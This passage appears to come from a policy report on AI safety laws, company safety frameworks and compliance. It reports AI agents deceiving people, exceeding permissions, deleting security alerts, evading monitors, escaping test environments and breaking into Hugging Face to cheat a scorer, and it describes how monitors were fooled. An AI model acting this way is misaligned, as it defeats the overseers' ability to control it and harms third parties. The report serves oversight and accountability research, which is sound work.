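| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Own method | Not named | Own method; reports in 15 days | Own method | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
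| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Own method, in detail | Not named | Own method; reports in 72 hours | Own method | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Own method | Not named | Own method; reports in 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
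| Colorado, 2024 act | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Impact assessment for discrimination | Could support a defence | Annual review; reports in 90 days | None | $20,000 per violation | Repealed May 2026 |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Developers and users of automated decision tools | None | None | Notices and human review for consumers | None | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Standards pending | Standards pending | Standards pending | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | None | September 2026 |
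| South Korea AI Basic Act | Largest models and high-impact systems | Required | Not named | Incident monitoring and response | Results go to the government | 30 million won | January 2026 |

The EU and South Korea prescribe practices but leave companies a lot of freedom over methods. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to have a process and follow it, but let them decide how demanding it is. Illinois also requires audits to check that developers follow their process. These audits will be most useful for companies whose frameworks contain promises specific enough to test.

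The duties also weaken or disappear as the harm becomes more ordinary. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to plan for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but it doesn't require an application developer that connects the same model to a pharmacy's ordering system to list hazards, red-team the resulting assistant or monitor it. Medical-device or pharmacy rules may cover some of what the assistant does. Where they don't, a parent whose child received an adult dose would have to rely on negligence or product liability law after the injury.

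## What do AI companies do now?

The American frontier laws mostly hold large developers to rules they write themselves, so the laws' effect depends largely on what those rules contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework. The current frameworks from five of them are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

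| Company | Version | What the framework covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse; misaligned models and automated AI research |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
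| xAI | June 2026 | Openness to abuse; worrying tendencies such as deception; skills with harmful uses |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although the company tests for them and reports the results in its system cards. OpenAI's three categories leave out the manipulation of people, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026, has risk tiers for both harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires developers to analyse. OpenAI says the new document explains how it meets legal requirements, and that the older document is its foundation. The law has therefore changed what OpenAI documents, and may have changed what it tests.

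All five companies wrote these documents to address severe or catastrophic harm. A pharmacy assistant that gives a child an adult dose would fall far below all of their thresholds.

### What triggers stronger safeguards

Most of the frameworks set safeguards according to what a model can do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many clean tests are enough, whether 300 or 30,000.

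Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold improvement. Gains of this kind multiply, so two years' progress in one year would be an improvement of

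9 × 9 = 81 times

In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model does not cross this part of the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI agents then doubled it, the pace would be back to where it started, and Anthropic would conclude that the model had not crossed this part of the threshold. The company reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That may be right for a while, but the agents would already have doubled the speed of research, and the shortage could end within a year.

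The consequences of crossing a threshold have also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to alone. It still commits to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

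Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious point about total risk to the world, but it fits awkwardly with a duty of care. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* did what their competitors did, and Hand still found them liable for the missing radios. Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, which is closer to Hand's reasoning.

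A company can also do more than its framework requires. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current. Unless one of the two situations above applied, the company could end the pause without breaking its framework. A pause in general release also doesn't by itself limit what engineers do with a model internally.

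### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum has the power to approve new models (Google, 2026).

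In each case, the decision-makers work for the company that wants to launch the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic has more checks on paper. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But that review covers procedure, so a company that followed every step would pass even if it reached a bad decision.

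### Thresholds in place of hazard analysis

Anthropic's policy requires the company to specify "threat models", the particular ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The policy does not mention STPA, fault trees or any other standard method for finding them. Meta's approach is somewhat like a fault tree, since it starts from specific catastrophic outcomes in each risk area.

xAI refers to NIST's risk management framework, to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and to red-teaming protocols from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These help a company to organise its work, but they don't lead an analyst through each control action as STPA does. xAI has also changed how it divides up the subject. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was built around malicious use and loss of control. By December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had turned to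 the behaviour of models, because one behaviour can contribute to some risks and not others. A model that is better at hacking makes a rogue AI more likely, for example, but hardly affects the risk of bioterrorism.

A capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide when to worry about a model, but it is much less useful for finding faults in the organisation around the model. Carlucci and colleagues noticed one such fault, which was that nobody had been assigned the power to restrict a model. Similarly, a test of biological knowledge will not show that nobody is on duty when the monitoring fails.

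Frequent revisions also make the frameworks harder to check. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small and the company logged them publicly, but an auditor would have to work out which version applied on the day of each decision.

### Inside a risk report

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Anthropic also publishes a broader document every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Engineers may use a model for months before its release, so the regular document can disclose a risk earlier than a system card would.

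Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is written much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims, several with subclaims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm undetected. Another is that severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

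The argument therefore depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means. If it means a 2% chance, and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. It could be lower, because a misaligned model might never attempt one. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the maximum rises to 2%. Both readings are reasonable, but under the Hand formula a 1.2-percentage-point difference in the chance of a catastrophe would justify a huge amount of extra precaution.

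Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as the models grow. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use. Automated monitors check records of the agents' work afterwards, while sandboxes, code reviews and blocking classifiers are meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect. The document also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well spot gaps that tired employees miss, but Claude is reviewing a judgement about whether models like itself can be trusted.

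Anthropic has also compared two forms of red-teaming. It runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards, and it aimed to build an internal method that found at least as much as the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that an automated system had met this goal, in a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. This is more informative than a statement that red-teaming took place, because it measures how effective the testers are. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

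### What outside reviewers could see

METR reviewed parts of the August report under two different sets of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

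METR also received extensive private data for the chapter on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if the public report is significantly redacted and the company itself has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private.

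Better access did not let the public see much more. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

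According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR still depends on their goodwill, because a developer that disliked a review could decline the next one.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

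METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

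According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

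The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading his or her notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to evade the monitors in the same way. That protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing the plan down.

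METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two from companies that wanted to remain anonymous. Twenty-five involved both deception and overreach, and in five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely.

No agent in the incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an incident in which an agent had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR accepts that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

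The list can't show how often agents misbehave, either, because nobody counted the tasks on which they behaved well. After a quick review, METR picked the 18 cases it found most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. A copy of Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the severity of all 44 cases on the list, including seven from its own system card, within set tiers.

The assessment is still valuable because it covered companies as a whole, including models they had not released. METR thinks periodic assessments like this one are more promising than examining each model at launch, and it ran a second exercise between August and October 2026. The findings go out of date quickly. METR warned in the spring that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and in July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. The Decoder's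 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR then asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, has expert reviewers grade AI companies in six domains. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI failed, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French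 company Mistral, which came last.

Reviewers can grade only what they can see, which is the usual objection to such an index. A company that tests carefully in private may do worse than one that publishes an impressive account of average work. Meta, for instance, rose in the index after its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous framework and a safety report for its Muse Spark model. Meta may have improved its testing, its publications or both.

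Disclosure can also count against a company. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents in METR's collection, so ranking developers by that list would put Anthropic last. The index ranks Anthropic first and attributes this partly to its relatively strong transparency. Neither ranking measures how often the companies' agents misbehave.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by grading only the written commitments. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, and readers can check each score against the documents. The criteria come from established AI standards and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the view that people may expect similar assurance from AI companies. This is a fair test of what a company has promised, but it cannot show whether the company has done what it promised.

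### Away from the frontier

The application developer that built the pharmacy assistant does not train frontier models, so it has no reason to publish a safety framework and nobody grades it. Its customers may never learn whether it tested the assistant in Spanish. Even the specialists at NIST's workshops complained that they lacked standards for monitoring, and a small software firm is unlikely to have developed its own.

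Some large companies monitor ordinary products. Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse and other problems after launch, drawing on logs, user feedback, social media and reports from trusted partners. A smaller firm could copy most of this cheaply. But Google's description leaves out how many problems the system misses and how long repairs take, which a customer would need to know to judge it.

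Engineers who make medical devices and cars start with much more guidance than AI engineers do. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale. Car makers use ISO 26262 for faults in electronic systems. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A higher rating means stricter rules for design and testing, so brake software gets far more scrutiny than radio software.

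The same ratings would work reasonably well for the pharmacy. A wrong dose for a child could be fatal, parents ask about doses every night, and few would notice the mistake, so it would rank near the top. A wrong answer about opening hours would rank near the bottom. An application developer could complete these ratings in an afternoon, but is free to skip them unless the assistant counts as a medical device or another kind of regulated product.

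## Do companies follow the safety processes they publish?

The pharmacy chain's website might promise that a pharmacist reads 100 of the assistant's conversations every day. If nobody reads any, the chain has not done the review it promised. If the pharmacist reads Monday's conversations three weeks later, the review is late, and some customers may have taken a wrong dose in the meantime. If a language model reads them instead of the pharmacist, the review is weaker than promised. If the website promises only "regular expert review", nobody can tell whether the chain has kept its promise.

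An inspector would need the chain's records to find a missing or late review, and some knowledge of pharmacy to recognise a weak one. Anyone can spot a vague promise by reading it, so outsiders have documented that problem better than the others.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report faults. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, compared with about half if both had guessed at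 random, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, a difference of one indicator. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every kind of risk named in the pledge. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also print a figure of 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

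A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have skipped the step or done it without saying so. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other ways. A company could earn a point for a modest step even if it was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Several got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because they made no models that produce either. The companies could therefore have done more than the 53% reflects, but done it less well.

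These scores describe models and practices from 2024, so they are now out of date. The flaw in the pledges is still relevant, though. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to state the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

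The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that signed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight signatories had apparently still not published one ten months after the deadline. This failure is relatively easy to establish because it only requires checking whether a framework is public.

The best of the twelve published frameworks earned about a third of the available points, and the median score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could have improved substantially by copying their competitors. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its commitments, but violations are harder to detect when the framework is vague.

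In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in their title. The framework says that it requires certain safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces a risk. Ten months after OpenAI adopted the framework, one of its requirements became the subject of a public dispute.

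### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) more cautiously said that OpenAI was treating the model as High as a precaution, because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level.

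The framework sets out the consequences in a table. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The next column describes the risk that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. That description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

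*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model rated High also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company also said it was obeying California's SB 53, which binds large developers to their own frameworks. It had already acknowledged in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

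The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The condition about autonomy appears in OpenAI's explanation of the risk, not in its list of requirements. Another table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement would add little. OpenAI's best argument is that a safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and this risk depends on a model being able to act alone for a long time.

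Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It told Fortune that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on measures of autonomous work.

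The system card has evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside test of long, multi-stage attacks, but US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, and used the key to delete the alerts. The model had been told to hack, so this doesn't show that it was misaligned, but safeguards against misalignment have to contain this kind of skill.

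OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but it checked the records after the fact. It conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI took a weaker version of the required step. If OpenAI is right, it didn't have to take that step, but it had published a safety rule that it had to reinterpret on the day the rule first mattered. Companies will sometimes write unclear rules by accident, but they would be more convincing if they clarified them before they had a model to release.

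The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It later took public action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the office had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena by the end of September, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may not settle the meaning of the February wording.

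A similar argument followed over the framework's top level, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. A model reaches it if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes several critics who thought the models behind the Hugging Face breach had reached this level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but accepted that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. OpenAI says it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so two honest assessors could disagree about whether OpenAI had to halt development.

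Those models reportedly worked on their own for days, which makes it harder for OpenAI to reuse its February defence. This does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders.

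The false tip that Claude submitted was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. It also took the substantial step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

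It is less clear that the delay broke a promise. Anthropic's August risk report says that automated monitors check the records of its agents' work afterwards, and a check two months later fits that description. California's 15-day reporting limit probably wouldn't apply, because a false tip that injures nobody falls well short of a critical safety incident. Even if it did apply, the 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that took two months to discover an incident could still meet the deadline.

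Anthropic had already searched its records for a different kind of incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the company's disclosure on 30 July that some models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's search covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluations, so it could easily have missed a false police tip sent during other work.

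In September Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's behaviour in the hacking tests was misaligned, but considered it narrow. Claude had kept trying to solve the exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should be much faster than reading records afterwards. It may not stop the next false tip, though, because filling in a form on a public website doesn't look much like an escape when the test deliberately gives the model a browser.

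### When the law requires disclosure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants unless an auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify the applicants.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only nineteen published audits in the first six months. That is very few for a city of New York's size, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers were using software that the law covers. When an employer has no audit on its website, an applicant can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to its software.

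Employers also have little reason to publish bias audits. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500 for a first violation. Publishing an audit that showed bias could cost an employer more, because a rejected applicant might use it in a discrimination claim.

An employer that does publish an audit may not have learned much from it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For example, a tool might rate men and women about equally overall, while the employer interviews only the top 5%, most of whom are men. An audit of the overall ratings could miss that disparity.

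Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, filed the report that the law required but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's sensors had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

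The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes how Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, the road-safety agency. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA officials by video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical difficulties prevented the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, although it was required to cover events after the impact. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

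Cruise handed over the video but left the report as it was. It may have thought the video was disclosure enough, but it later admitted to filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. They credited Cruise for investigating itself, publishing the findings and making sure the employees responsible no longer worked there.

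NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million and put it under closer supervision for at least two years. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting, disclose its mileage and summarise its software updates. It also added detail to its reports on four other crashes. SFist (2024) reports that California's utilities commission fined Cruise a further $112,500, and that a settlement with the injured woman was said to be between $8 million and $12 million. The three fines for what Cruise told the authorities total about $2.1 million, so the settlement may have cost four to six times as much.

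### Why nobody knows how large the gap is

Outsiders mostly see the documents that companies choose to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

Counting only the lapses that become public could easily rank developers in the wrong order, as with METR's list of agent incidents. If one developer has 10 lapses in a year and discloses 8, while its rival has 40 and discloses 2, the first will look worse despite having a quarter as many lapses. The rival's customers might even cite its apparently better record as a reason for choosing it.

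The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures of the model's High rating, the weakness in the company's internal monitoring and the lack of a good test for autonomy. The same system card reported that OpenAI's red-teamers had found six universal jailbreaks for one of its safeguards, and that AISI had developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI also revealed the Hugging Face breach itself, although California's reporting rules did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

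Publishing more raises a company's score on the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues awarded points for public evidence of good practice. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has published guidance on carrying out such commitments. They may have safer practices than the other ten companies, or they may just document them better. OpenAI's first place in 2024 and its prominence in the 2026 disputes both partly reflect how much it publishes, so neither reliably shows how often it keeps its promises.

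New York's total of nineteen also includes only published audits. The true number could have been higher if some employers commissioned audits and kept them private, though they would still have broken the rule requiring publication.

NHTSA found Cruise's omission because it had asked for the video and could compare it with the report. Without the video, the agency would have had a written account that arrived on time and looked complete. One case can't show how often companies leave something out, particularly since regulators tend to look hardest at serious crashes. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of reports against the companies' own records.

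## Why did warnings inside OpenAI fail to stop the 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. During the test, agents running on those models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

Most of the public information about earlier warnings comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

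| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found |
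| 7 July | No new warning | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | No alert while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 and 21 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They told Hugging Face, then the public |

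### Where each response broke down

A team noticed in May what the agents were doing, but agents were still trading messages a month later, so the observation apparently did not reach anyone who treated it as urgent. That suggests poor escalation, though the hazard analysis may also have been at fault. A team that sees agents working together to get around network limits will probably treat it as a bug unless somebody has already listed it as a hazard.

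The alert on 27 June offered a better chance to prevent the breach. It came the day after agents gained administrator control of an internal service that supplies software packages. Responders traced the activity to the right test and realised that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff still advised letting the test run.

OpenAI's staff may have had an understandable reason to let the test continue. The agents had been told to hack, so signs of hacking would have looked normal, and engineers who stopped at every such sign would never finish a test. But OpenAI had given the agents particular targets, and its own network was not one of them. Stopping would also have caused a fairly short delay, since the interruption in July lasted only about two days. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" on the question, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped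 the test themselves or would have had to persuade someone else.

By 5 July the problem was hard to overlook because the agents' activity had overloaded the service and stopped it working. Responders took the service offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. The clearest failure of escalation in the episode was that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier.

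The repairs closed the agents' way out but left them a reason to look for another, because many of the test's tasks seem to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent had also tried to break out during training in May, after OpenAI accidentally gave it a task it could not complete. A hazard analysis of what persistent agents do when they cannot finish their work might have identified this danger before July.

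OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by its red team to break out of the repaired environment before the tests resumed.

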